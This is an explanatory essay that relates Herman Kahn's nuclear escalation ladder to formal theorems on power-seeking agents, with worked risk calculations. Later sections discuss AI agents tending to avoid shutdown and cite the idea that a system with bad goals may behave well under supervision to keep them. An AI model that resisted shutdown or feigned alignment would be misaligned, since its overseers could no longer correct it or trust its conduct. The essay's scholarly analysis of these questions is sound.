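# Does climbing an escalation ladder preserve or foreclose future options?

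## What do escalation ladder, option and power-seeking mean?

An escalation ladder is a list of possible moves in a conflict, ordered from the mildest to the most violent. Each move is called a rung. The American strategist Herman Kahn made the idea famous in 1965, while studying how a quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union might grow into a nuclear war, and strategists have drawn up ladders ever since. Power-seeking is a newer term from the theory of artificial intelligence. It refers to the tendency of an agent (a person, a state or a machine) to protect itself, gather resources and keep its choices open, because these help with almost any goal. Together, the two ideas raise the question of whether an agent that values its future options has more reason to climb the ladder or to stay near the bottom.

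Suppose gunmen attacked a government's border post this morning, killed a dozen soldiers and returned to their camp across the frontier. The government can bomb the camp tonight or hold back, and either choice closes some futures. Bombing makes it possible to destroy the camp and perhaps frighten the neighbouring country into restraining the gunmen. But the deaths at the camp can't be undone, and the neighbour may now send its own air force, which it had no reason to do yesterday. Holding back preserves more of the present situation, including the option to bomb next week. But the camp may be empty by then, and a neighbour that faced no consequences for one raid may allow another.

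India has faced something close to this. When gunmen linked to Pakistan attacked its parliament in 2001, India sent its main forces toward the border, but so slowly that Pakistan had time to mobilise and other countries had time to intervene. *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a prize-winning 2022 student essay by Lo, Ng and Lo, traces what came next. Indian planners developed a doctrine called Cold Start, for quick strikes small enough to give Pakistan no excuse for a nuclear reply. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, which many analysts saw as an attempt to make even those limited strikes carry a risk of nuclear war. Cold Start had given India a new option, but the Nasr made it riskier to use.

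Here, an option is a future outcome, or a chance of one, that an agent can still bring about from its current position. India lost an option in 2001 through delay alone, without using force.

### Kahn's ladder

Lo and colleagues place Kahn's escalation ladder between two other pictures of conflict. On the ladder, conflict rises in steps, and a state may be strong on some steps and weak on others. In the first of the other pictures, there is only peace or total war, so a leader who believes it will treat any sharp move as the start of total war. In the second, violence can be adjusted smoothly, and a leader will expect to get exactly as much as he orders. He will be wrong, because opponents and accidents also affect the level of violence.

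In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn set out an escalation ladder of 44 rungs in seven groups, separated by six thresholds, also called firebreaks. A threshold is a gap between rungs that the parties treat as a change in the kind of conflict.

| Rungs | Group | One rung in it | Threshold at the top of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis maneuvering | Ostensible crisis (1) | Don't rock the boat |
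| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force (5) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war (12) | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | First deliberate local nuclear attack (21) | Central sanctuary (the enemy's homeland) |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Demonstration attack on the homeland (26) | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Slow-motion war against weapons (34) | City targeting |
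| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Spasm war (44) | None |

In an ostensible crisis, neither side takes the other's demands seriously, according to The Harvard Crimson's 1965 review of the book. By rung 12, both sides are losing many people but not using nuclear weapons. Rung 15, "barely nuclear war", lies below the "no nuclear use" threshold even though a nuclear weapon goes off. Kahn had in mind an accident, an unauthorised launch, or a deliberate attack that the attacker passes off as unintended, according to the hobbyists' transcription in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. The threshold therefore depends on how the parties interpret an explosion. On rung 44, a nation fires everything it has. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counted almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after rung 15.

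Kahn meant the ladder as a list of options. In passages from his book collected by the Hudson Institute, he wrote that many fairly continuous paths run from a low-level crisis to all-out war, and that nobody has to follow any of them. Leaders choose at every rung. Kahn thought annihilation was unlikely to come by accident, but he allowed that nations might choose to climb the whole way.

He also compared escalation to an elevator in a department store with seven floors, each with its own range of goods, and considered this image as useful as the ladder. The elevator makes it easier to see than the ladder does that a side finds a different set of moves when it goes up a floor. Whether it gains or loses by going up depends on what those moves are.

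Kahn acknowledged that the ladder metaphor has faults. Some rungs should be higher or lower, depending on history and circumstance. Breaking off diplomatic relations (rung 10), for example, might signal that two nations are close to war, or it might just look foolish. He also listed four objections to the upper rungs, from least to most important: they assume rational leaders, they deal poorly with ambiguity and uncertainty, there are acceptable alternatives to such violence, and the whole arrangement is unstable in the long run.

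Later critics have questioned whether two enemies could share a ladder at all. Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND study for the US Army, point out that both sides would have to see the same rungs, put them in the same order and agree on which one they occupy. Newer weapons make that harder. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, asks where on the ladder a disabling but reversible Chinese attack on American military satellites would belong, and there is no obvious answer. Mazarr and colleagues adopt a definition in which a conflict escalates when its intensity or scope grows past a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, so one side can escalate without knowing it.

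### The moving staircase

"Escalator" began as a trade name for a moving stairway, and in the 1920s "to escalate" meant to ride on one, according to Fritinancy's *Word of the week*. Strategists borrowed the image in the 1950s because an escalator carries its riders to the next floor even if they soon wish it would not. According to Freedman (2024), in *Escalation, Red Lines, Risk and the Russo-Ukraine War*, the image came up in debates over whether the sides could keep a nuclear war limited. The people who used it thought they could not, because each side would feel bound to match what the other did and because war is full of miscalculation and bad luck.

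Critics replied that escalators also run down, and that a rider can get off at the floors in between. Wordsworth dates the first record of "de-escalate" to 1964, a year before Kahn's book. Kahn's ladder implied more control than the critics' escalator, because a climber moves by his own effort, can look at the next rung before he reaches for it, and can stop. Freedman calls the phrase "escalation ladder" "one of the great oxymorons of strategic thought", since "escalation" had meant a motion that nobody could control.

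Not everyone accepted the new image. *War's Logic* (2021), a history of American strategic thought, concludes that Kahn argued "largely in vain" for escalation as a form of bargaining with stopping places along the way. Hanska (2020), in *Rethinking the unthinkable*, credits Kahn for his many caveats but thinks the ladder still tempts people to believe they can pause and come down whenever they like. Mazarr and colleagues repeat an earlier RAND quip about the same weakness, that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Vick (1983), also writing for RAND, had already addressed this in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence* by turning the ladder over. Each lower rung is a more severe escalation, with total nuclear war at the bottom, and a side can either climb down carefully or slip.

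The two images have different implications for options. On Kahn's ladder, a side that climbs one rung can still choose whether to climb the next, so it loses little freedom and may improve its position. On the moving staircase, it gives up that choice when it first steps on. A real crisis might well resemble the ladder for the first few rungs and the staircase after that.

### Coercion and dominance

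Most moves on the ladder are meant to change what the opponent does. Deterrence uses threats to keep an opponent from acting; compellence uses threats or force to make it act or stop something it has begun. The government with the ruined border post deters if it warns its neighbour against a second raid, and compels if it bombs until the neighbour shuts the camps. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Hanska quotes, observed that brute force works when a state uses it, while the power to hurt works best when the state holds it in reserve. A threat is therefore a kind of option, and a state that carries it out has less left to threaten.

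Escalation dominance is the ability to fight at the next higher level on better terms than the opponent, so that the opponent has no good reply. Fitzsimmons describes the stronger version that American strategists had in mind, which is superiority across so many rungs that the rival always expects to lose by escalating further. This superiority will not deter a rival that doubts it or fails to notice it.

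### Options as ends and as means

Agents with unrelated goals can have the same reasons to seek power. One agent may want to cure a disease, another to win an election and a third to own every stamp ever printed, but each will do worse if it is dead, broke or out of options. So an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can still guess that it will tend to stay alive, collect resources and keep its options open. AI theorists call this instrumental convergence. It is a claim about most goals and has exceptions, the clearest of which is an agent whose goal is to be switched off. Alexander Turner and co-authors later made the idea measurable with a quantity they named POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

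An option-maximizer is an agent that picks the action leaving it the most valuable range of options. The term covers two kinds of agent. One values options for their own sake, as a miser values money. The other values them as a means to something else, and will gladly give them up once it finds what it wants. Until then, the two look the same.

Seeking options as a means and seeking them for their own sake can lead to different choices as early as rung 4, the hardening of positions. Kahn noted that governments at this point use "bridge-burning" acts, deliberately making it harder for themselves to back down so that the other side will believe they mean it. An agent that wants options as a means might do this if giving up its own retreat wins it the disputed province. An agent that wants options for their own sake would be giving up something it values, so it would burn the bridge only if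 the bluff left it with a richer set of choices afterwards. The difference grows on higher rungs, where an agent with a definite goal may accept an irreversible step if that step achieves the goal.

### Three ways a step can be irreversible

An irreversible step is a move after which an agent can no longer return to the earlier situation. The word covers three different obstacles.

Some steps are physically irreversible. Nobody can unsink a ship or bring back the people of a bombed city.

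Other steps are strategically irreversible, meaning that the agent can undo its own act but not the opponent's reply. Suppose the attacker in Fitzsimmons's imagined satellite attack ends it after an hour, and every satellite works again. During that hour, the partly blinded opponent may have scattered its missile forces or fired some of its missiles.

Some steps can be reversed, but governments choose not to reverse them, perhaps because each fears looking weak or is waiting for the other to go first. In the Hudson Institute collection, Kahn remarks that one side alone can start a quarrel, but it usually takes two to make an agreement. Mazarr and colleagues find that once belligerents have broken a limit, they have trouble restoring it except by ending the war.

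An agent counting its options has to treat these cases differently. Physical destruction eliminates futures. A strategic change leaves some of them possible, but the agent now needs the opponent's cooperation to reach them. The difficult case is a descent that nobody takes, which still counts as an option under the definition above because the agent could take it. An agent that climbs believing it can always come down may therefore be right that descent is possible but still never descend.

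### Two positions

On one view, an agent that values options should climb. The stronger side determines how many options the other has, so a weak position low on the ladder may offer fewer real choices than a strong one higher up. A side with escalation dominance can keep escalating, stop or set terms, and its opponent has no good response to any of these. Restraint also has a drawback. The New York Review of Books quotes Kahn's warning that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm "is likely to get a very bad bargain". Since strength helps with most goals, agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek it by climbing.

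The opposite view starts from the same values but favors staying on a low rung, because a side can usually climb later but may never be able to come back down. The top of the ladder is destruction, a terminal state, meaning one that the agent can never leave. A side can reach the top without intending to. In a 1962 passage that Hanska quotes, Kahn described a limited move that looks safe but sets off a disastrous sequence, in a crisis that neither side thinks is worth a war. Ordinary gamblers who lose can play again, but a side that loses a nuclear gamble may not get another chance, as the reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarked. Since an agent can pursue hardly any goal after it stops existing, agents with very different goals would all have reason to avoid the rungs where one mistake could destroy them.

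## What do the power-seeking theorems say about irreversible steps?

Both positions depend on how many options a side has on one rung compared with how many it would have on the next, but neither includes an exact comparison. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) supplied a way to measure this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They had AI systems in mind, but the mathematics applies to any agent that moves between situations and cannot always go back.

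The theorems apply to Markov decision processes, which work like a one-player board game with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, so anything about the past that still matters has to be part of the state. In the border crisis, one state might be "camp intact, neighbour's air force on the ground". Bombing would lead with some probability to "camp destroyed, air force on the ground", and otherwise to "camp destroyed, air force flying".

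A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number, which the agent collects each time it is in that state. The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value if γ is 0.99, but a reward only ten steps away keeps about 0.1 per cent if γ is 0.5. The length of a step matters too, since a minister who discounts the future by 1 per cent a day is far less patient than one who discounts it by 1 per cent a year.

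### The definition of POWER

A philosopher might define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn that into a formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's state, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with goal R can expect to collect from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s. The total of an endless stream of rewards grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to turn the total into something like an average reward per step.

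Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state has no choices left, so its POWER is the average reward, 0.5. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will pick the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. With n lasting outcomes within reach, the chance that all n rewards fall below x is x^n, so the best reward averages n/(n+1). Each extra outcome therefore adds less than the one before, with the second raising POWER by 0.17 and the tenth by less than 0.01.

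An outcome also has to last to count in full. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. A very patient agent there has POWER of about 0.58, compared with 0.67 if it could stay in both states. Likewise, a show of force that a government can stage but not sustain is worth less as an option than a position it can hold.

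A state's POWER depends on the distribution of goals being considered. If every goal in that distribution rewards only the terminal state, the terminal state has the most POWER. So ranking rungs by POWER requires an assumption about what the agent might want.

### Reversible moves hardly matter to a patient agent

Turner and colleagues prove (Proposition 5.5) that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, then the states differ in POWER by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

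The proof is that an agent in the worse state can reach the better one in one move, collecting at least b during that move, and then has everything the better state offers. That one-move delay matters a lot to an agent that cares mostly about the immediate future, but hardly at all to one that cares equally about the next thousand moves.

The bound adds up over successive moves. Nineteen moves separate rung 1 of Kahn's ladder from rung 20, the last below his "no nuclear use" threshold. If a side could make every one of those moves in either direction with certainty, then at γ = 0.999 rungs 1 and 20 would differ in POWER by at most 0.019, and an agent that cared only about options would have little preference between them. So for a patient agent, only irreversibility can make neighbouring rungs differ much in POWER. The assumption of certain reversal fails by rung 12, a large conventional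 war, which nobody can reverse with certainty.

Moves that the agent can probably, but not certainly, reverse have to count as irreversible. A slow descent does little harm if it is sure to work. If it takes ten steps, repeating the argument ten times gives a maximum difference of about 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. Uncertainty does more harm, because if there is a one in five chance that the way down has closed, moving γ closer to 1 does not shrink the loss.

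By contrast, a government loses no POWER if it could climb down but never will, because V* assumes that the agent always makes its best move. POWER therefore overstates the options of a government that is too proud to climb down.

### Forks that an agent cannot revisit

When steps are irreversible, an agent has to choose between branches, and Turner and colleagues have two results about which branch it will tend to take. In both, they compare branches by checking whether a larger one contains a copy of a smaller one. It does if, after swapping the labels of some states in pairs, the agent could do everything on the larger branch that it could do on the smaller.

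Both results also use "most" in a special sense. Any goal's rewards can be shuffled among the states in every possible way. A statement holds for most goals if, whichever goal we start with, it is true for at least as many of the shuffled versions as it is false for. This is weaker than the usual meaning of "most", because a tie is enough and all the shuffled versions are treated as equally likely.

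Proposition 6.9 holds however patient the agent is. If branch A contains a copy of branch B, and the agent can never return to the fork once it has taken B, then A leads to at least as much POWER for most goals. If, in addition, the agent can enter the two branches only by choosing them at the fork, then A is also at least as likely to be the best choice. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase immediately strictly reduces what the robot can bring about, so leaving it alone is better for most goals. They admit that the copying condition is hard to satisfy.

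Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply, but it covers only perfectly patient agents, which maximise their average reward over an endless future. Such an agent cares only about where it ends up, which can be a state it stays in or a cycle it repeats forever. If one set of these lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set shares a state with the remaining outcomes worth considering, then for most goals the agent tends to end up in the larger set. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player turns left, a ghost kills him and the game stops in a single terminal state. If he turns right, thousands of lasting outcomes remain. Turning right is therefore better for most goals, and most of those goals have nothing to do with the score.

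On an escalation ladder, this looks like a strong argument for staying away from the top. It applies less to the middle rungs, because the theorem covers where an agent ends up, not which states it passes through. A patient robot tends not to stay in the centre of a room forever, but it may well cross the centre on its way to the door. Similarly, a patient government may enter an intense crisis if it expects to get out again. The theorem does apply to entering a terminal state, because an agent that enters one stays there.

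An agent's best move is not always the one that leads to the most POWER. On a small board constructed by Turner and colleagues, going north leads to POWER of 0.75 and going north-east leads to 0.67, yet north is the best move for just a third of goals. The northern route can reach three lasting outcomes, but the other route reaches two of them more directly, so an agent that wants one of those two does better going north-east. An option-maximizer that values options for their own sake goes north, while one that values them as a means goes north only if it wants the third outcome or has yet to learn what it wants.

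### Why climbing cannot add options for a perfectly patient agent

Neither result about forks quite fits an ordinary rung, because a government that waits today can often climb tomorrow. Holding is then not a separate branch, since it leads to the upper rungs as well. The following derivation covers that case. It is not in Turner and colleagues' paper, although it starts from a lemma in their appendix:

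POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − γ) × (lowest average reward at the next step) + γ × (highest average POWER at the next step)

The averages are over the states that might follow an action, and the lowest and highest are over the available actions. At γ = 1 the first term disappears, so the POWER of the present state is at least as great as the expected POWER after any available action. For a perfectly patient agent in a fixed environment, then, no action raises expected POWER.

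By this measure, a government doesn't gain options when it mobilises its army, because it already had them. A state's POWER includes everything the agent could reach from that state by playing well, so the POWER of the lower rung already includes the option to mobilise. When the government climbs, it uses that option and may lose others that it can't get back.

Climbing can therefore leave a state with more options than waiting in only two ways. One is that both reduce its options, but climbing reduces them less. India faced this situation in 2001, when its option to strike shrank while its forces were still moving. Striking earlier would not have given India more options than it had on the first day, but it might have left India with more than it ended up with.

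The other way is impatience. When γ is below 1, an agent gains by being closer to its outcomes. Rearranging the same lemma shows that one step can raise expected POWER by at most 1 − γ times the range of rewards. Suppose a side is one move away from a rung that gives direct access to nine lasting outcomes. At γ = 0.9, the move raises its POWER from 0.86 to 0.90. At γ = 0.99, the gain is only 0.004. A gain of this kind can decide a close choice, but for a patient agent it is too small to justify much risk.

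### How much risk is worth taking?

How much risk is acceptable depends on how many outcomes are at stake. Suppose a perfectly patient side has a chance to climb that lapses if it does nothing. Holding leaves it four lasting outcomes to choose from. A successful climb gives it nine, but with probability p the climb goes wrong and ends in a terminal state. The numbers are invented, and rewards are independent and uniform as before.

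Holding leads to POWER of 4/5, or 0.8. A successful climb leads to 9/10, or 0.9, and disaster to 0.5. The expected POWER after climbing is 0.9(1 − p) + 0.5p, which equals 0.8 when p = 0.25. An option-maximizer would climb if the risk were lower than that and hold if it were higher. This is consistent with the result that no action raises POWER. If climbing is perfectly safe and its nine outcomes are different from the four that follow holding, the side begins with thirteen outcomes and POWER of 0.93. It then loses 0.03 by climbing or 0.13 by holding.

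The break-even risk is lower when the same side has more to lose. If holding leaves nine outcomes and a safe climb gives nineteen, it falls to about 0.11, even though climbing still roughly doubles the number of outcomes. In general, if holding leaves n outcomes and a safe climb gives m, the break-even risk is 2(m − n)/((n + 1)(m − 1)). This never exceeds 2/(n + 1), however large m becomes. A side with 99 outcomes should therefore refuse a 3 per cent risk of destruction, no matter how many outcomes a safe climb would give.

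By the same formula, a side with only one outcome left should accept any risk short of certain destruction. This is partly realistic, since a cornered government has little to lose. But the model also oddly treats destruction like any other outcome. With random rewards, destruction is good under some goals and bad under others, so its average score is 0.5. Most governments would score it nearer to 0. The table gives the break-even risk under both assumptions.

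| Outcomes after holding | Outcomes after a safe climb | Break-even risk if destruction scores 0.5 | Break-even risk if destruction scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 19 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 19 | 39 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Scoring destruction at zero cuts the acceptable risk by half or more in every row but doesn't eliminate it. A side with four possible outcomes would still accept a one in ten chance of annihilation to have nine, which most people will find mad. This is partly because the model cannot represent a loss much worse than the worst ordinary outcome. An agent that gave destruction a large negative reward would accept far less risk, but it would then be acting on a known preference rather than only on the value of options.

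Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply to a gamble like this, because when climbing mixes good outcomes with a chance of disaster, its branch no longer contains an exact copy of the safe branch. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to meet. Comparing the two branches therefore requires calculating POWER directly. POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one branch has more POWER at perfect patience (γ = 1), it also has more for any agent that is patient enough.

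### The counting problem

All of these numbers depend on what the modeller counts as a separate outcome. Freedman counted almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons above rung 15 of Kahn's ladder. Suppose a modeller treats these as thirty lasting outcomes. A side that climbs into that region safely then has POWER of 30/31, or 0.97, and compared with holding four outcomes, the climb is worth up to a 36 per cent risk of destruction.

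But wars end, and a perfectly patient agent cares about what is left afterwards, not how the weapons were used. The thirty rungs may lead to only three distinguishable futures: one side's surrender, an exhausted truce and mutual ruin. Climbing is then worth at most 0.75, which is less than the 0.8 from holding, so no risk is acceptable. The two calculations assume the same weapons and differ only in how the modeller groups the outcomes.

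The trouble comes from assuming that each state's reward is independent of every other's. The best of thirty independent rewards is very likely to be high. But if ten kinds of ruin have nearly the same reward under every goal, having ten to choose from is hardly better than having one.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection to the theorems on this weakness. Thorstad starts with a board on which most goals lead the agent to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single terminal state. Thorstad then replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, each standing for some harmless activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other branch, and the theorems imply that most goals favour going in. Thorstad argues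 that this creates a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If they accept the result, dangerous AI could easily be made safe by offering it a Dreamland. They could reply that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then they can no longer rely on counting states, as the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown did.

A modeller can use the same trick at either end of an escalation ladder. The theorems will imply a preference for climbing if the modeller splits ruin into a thousand kinds, and for staying low if the modeller instead splits peace into a thousand possible trade agreements.

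One reasonable repair is to count two outcomes as different only if an agent might plausibly prefer one to the other. By that standard, peace probably does contain more futures than nuclear war, because people disagree about tariffs, borders and religion, but hardly anyone prefers one pattern of nuclear destruction to another. However, this repair requires a judgement about what agents want, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed not to require one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts from a different point and reaches a similar limit, finding that without information about an agent's goals, its options often can't be ranked by power at all.

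### One player, known rules, perfect play

A crisis differs from the model in several ways, most seriously in having more than one player. A Markov decision process treats an opponent as part of the environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man, which follow their rules whatever the player is planning. In a crisis, a neighbouring government tries to guess the plan and acts on its guess.

With one player, an extra option can never hurt, because the agent can ignore it. This basic property of POWER can fail against an opponent who looks ahead. For example, a neighbour that sees bombers ready to take off tonight may strike them this afternoon, and the side that owned them would have been safer without them. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER will tend to take it away from others.

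The model also assumes that the agent knows the table of probabilities well enough to find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out how strange this can be. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe a board on which one branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach, and the other leads to three, only one of which is easy to find. Reaching either of the remaining two requires a single correct action out of an astronomical number. A perfect player has more POWER on the second branch (0.75 against 0.67), but a player that hasn't found the hidden actions has more on the first (0.67 against 0.5).

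High rungs may well resemble that second branch. There may be a sequence of limited strikes and messages that would end a nuclear exchange on good terms, but a general staff with twenty minutes and broken communications is unlikely to find it. For such a staff, standard POWER overstates the value of climbing. Turner and colleagues define an adjusted version that counts only what the agent knows how to do.

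The assumption of perfect play matters less for the direction of the tendency. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that the tendency needs only what they call retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die, get a cherry or get an apple. If a utility function gives death 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the player chooses death. Swapping death's value with the cherry's makes him choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's instead makes him choose the apple. So for every setting that leads to death, there are two that lead to survival.

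The argument works for many imperfect agents, and trivially even for one that picks outcomes at random. It fails for an agent that always does the same thing whatever its settings. Some states in a crisis may be like that, if their war plans allow only one response. For other states, poor judgement does not necessarily remove the tendency, although it may well lead them to misjudge which branch is larger.

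### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad argues that even if all of these assumptions held, the theorems would still fail to predict what agents do. He separates two claims that writers on the subject often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

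A government may decline to destroy a neighbour's air force because it does not want to kill the pilots, even though destroying it would help with almost anything the government might want to do in the region. The theorems allow for this, since a reward function can penalize killing and a perfect player will take that penalty into account. But they give that function no more weight than any of its shuffled versions, including the one that rewards killing and penalizes peace.

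The strongest part of the objection is that an agent acts on its own goals, even if most rearrangements of those goals would favour something else. Thorstad compares this to a man who helps an old lady across the street. He could commit many crimes against her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out decent, since his upbringing had a great deal to do with it. Nor would adding more possible crimes to the list make him any more dangerous.

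*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), which makes an earlier version of the argument, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an agent, so they can show at most that designers should use some judgement. Constitutions, staff colleges and voters play a somewhat similar role for governments, because they help determine what leaders want. The paper also objects that the models describe agents intelligent enough to defeat humanity but unable to understand the reasons against doing so.

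Even a proof of Goal Pursuit would not establish how much an agent would give up for more options. An agent might prefer more options to fewer but give up very little to get them. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering others can reduce an agent's own options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

One reply, in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), defends the step from power being useful to agents seeking it, but only for agents that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives. Since power helps with such objectives, he expects these agents to seek it by default. He also allows that it may not be very hard to train the tendency out of a system if developers actively try. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes a way training could make things worse. A system with bad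 goals that expects its supervisors to punish bad behaviour will behave well and collect high rewards, which reinforce its bad goals.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) is the best reply to the complaint that the theorems leave out how agents get their goals. It considers only the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, rather than every permutation of rewards, and assumes that the agent learned one of these goals. It then proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it could either accept or avoid it. Training settles the agent's goals in the situations it has seen, but leaves much about them open elsewhere.

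Thorstad could answer that good training data and a capacity for moral learning narrow the remaining goals much further, and toward decent ones. That depends on the particular agent, and no theorem about shuffled rewards can settle it. So the objection succeeds against any attempt to predict from POWER alone whether a state or a machine will climb or hold back.

This objection has less force when the question is what an option-maximizer should do. An agent that values options for their own sake pursues them by definition, so the gap between usefulness and pursuit disappears. The comparison of branches and risks applies directly to that agent, subject to the counting problem and the missing second player. For an agent that wants options only as a means, POWER is a reasonable guide only while the agent's goal is unsettled.

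## When could climbing widen a side's options?

A second player matters because the response a government expects partly limits what it will do. The government with the ruined border post could close the road to its neighbour's port, but it will probably leave the road open if the neighbour has the stronger air force and might respond with air raids. It would have much less to fear if its own air force were stronger. An advantage on a high rung can therefore make the lower rungs safer to use, which is the strongest reason for an agent that values options to want such an advantage.

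### How dominance works from the top down

According to the argument from escalation dominance, a side that would win at the higher rungs of the ladder has more options at the lower ones. Suppose the government would win an air war and would keep the advantage if the neighbour fired missiles. Once in an air war, the neighbour could fight on and lose, settle on the government's terms, or fire its missiles and lose more. All of these are worse for the neighbour than having no air war, so if it thinks ahead, it will not start one. The government can then close the road or raid the camp without expecting bombers in reply. The neighbour has to be more careful with the same moves, because the government could respond with an air war it would win.

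The government gains this freedom by being able to climb, and it may never need to climb. The dominance argument compares a government that has a superior air force with one that lacks it, so it is consistent with the earlier result that no move can raise the POWER of a perfectly patient agent in a fixed environment. Sending the bombers helps only if the neighbour doubts their strength. A limited attack might then convince the neighbour, but people would die, and the neighbour might respond before it is convinced.

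American strategists had trouble applying this argument once Soviet nuclear forces approached the size of their own. A president who answered a Soviet advance in Europe with an all-out nuclear attack would have lost American cities in return, so presidents had few options between conventional defeat and mutual destruction. From the 1960s, planners tried to create more, which they called limited nuclear options. Fitzsimmons describes these as weapons and plans that might include using nuclear weapons first, but were meant to end a war short of catastrophe. They ranged from a harmless demonstration explosion to strikes on troops and small attacks on civilians. He quotes the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne, who in 1980 wanted American forces to deny the Soviet Union "any plausible hope of success at any level of strategic conflict".

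Limited options give a president more choices in the literal sense, but whether they give him more freedom depends on how the enemy replies. The top-down argument holds only if the enemy has no good reply anywhere.

A side that is losing in one kind of fighting can escape its opponent's superiority by responding with another. A country losing in the air might disable satellites or shut down an electrical grid, which a better air force can't prevent. Every new kind of weapon therefore adds another area in which the stronger side has to be ahead. As Fitzsimmons observes, such attacks also have no agreed place on the ladder, which makes it hard to say on which rung the stronger side would need to be superior.

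The weaker side can also accept more risk. Schelling called escalation a "competition in risk taking", in which resolve may matter at least as much as weapons. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might believe that their regime's survival depended on winning, while the United States would be fighting mainly for regional stability and its credibility with allies. If neither side can fully control a nuclear crisis, the side that will tolerate more danger may prevail even with weaker forces. Fitzsimmons thinks a strategy of dominance also makes misjudgement more likely. The stronger side may underestimate its opponent's resolve, and the weaker side may gamble on a brief chance to escalate successfully. In peacetime, openly seeking superiority can set off an arms race.

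He still wants the United States to keep a range of precise nuclear and non-nuclear options, but without trying to convince all its rivals that they will always be inferior. This position is easier to defend, because having a reply on most rungs takes much less than being able to win on all of them. It also achieves less, since a government with replies but no clear superiority cannot assume that its opponent will do nothing when it closes the road.

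### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney proposes a way to measure how much freedom a stronger position gives. He pictures an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy the agent could follow gives it a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Unlike POWER, this measure does not average over goals.

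"Wider" can mean several things. In the simplest sense, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. In a stricter sense, it must extend the range of lotteries in every direction, so that an agent with any goal can find one it prefers to any in the weaker position. A large gift of money comes close to this. Tarsney assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose one position over another if that position is more powerful in the first sense, and almost certain to if it is more powerful in the second.

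Such an agent may also take risks for a stronger position. In one of Tarsney's examples, the agent can stay where it is or gamble. The gamble leads to an outcome it dislikes with probability p, and otherwise to a more powerful position. If that position is stronger in every direction, any agent that cares at all about outcomes will gamble when p is small enough. The break-even risk is calculated as before, but with the agent's own values instead of averages over many goals. It is (S − C)/(S − B), where S, C and B are the values the agent places on the stronger position, its current position and the bad outcome, respectively.

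With S at 0.9 and B at 0, a comfortable side with C at 0.8 should accept a risk of up to 11 per cent, as in the earlier table, but a desperate side with C at 0.2 should accept up to 78 per cent. This example quantifies the objection about risk-taking. Dominance may therefore undermine itself, because worsening the opponent's current position raises the risk it will accept to escape.

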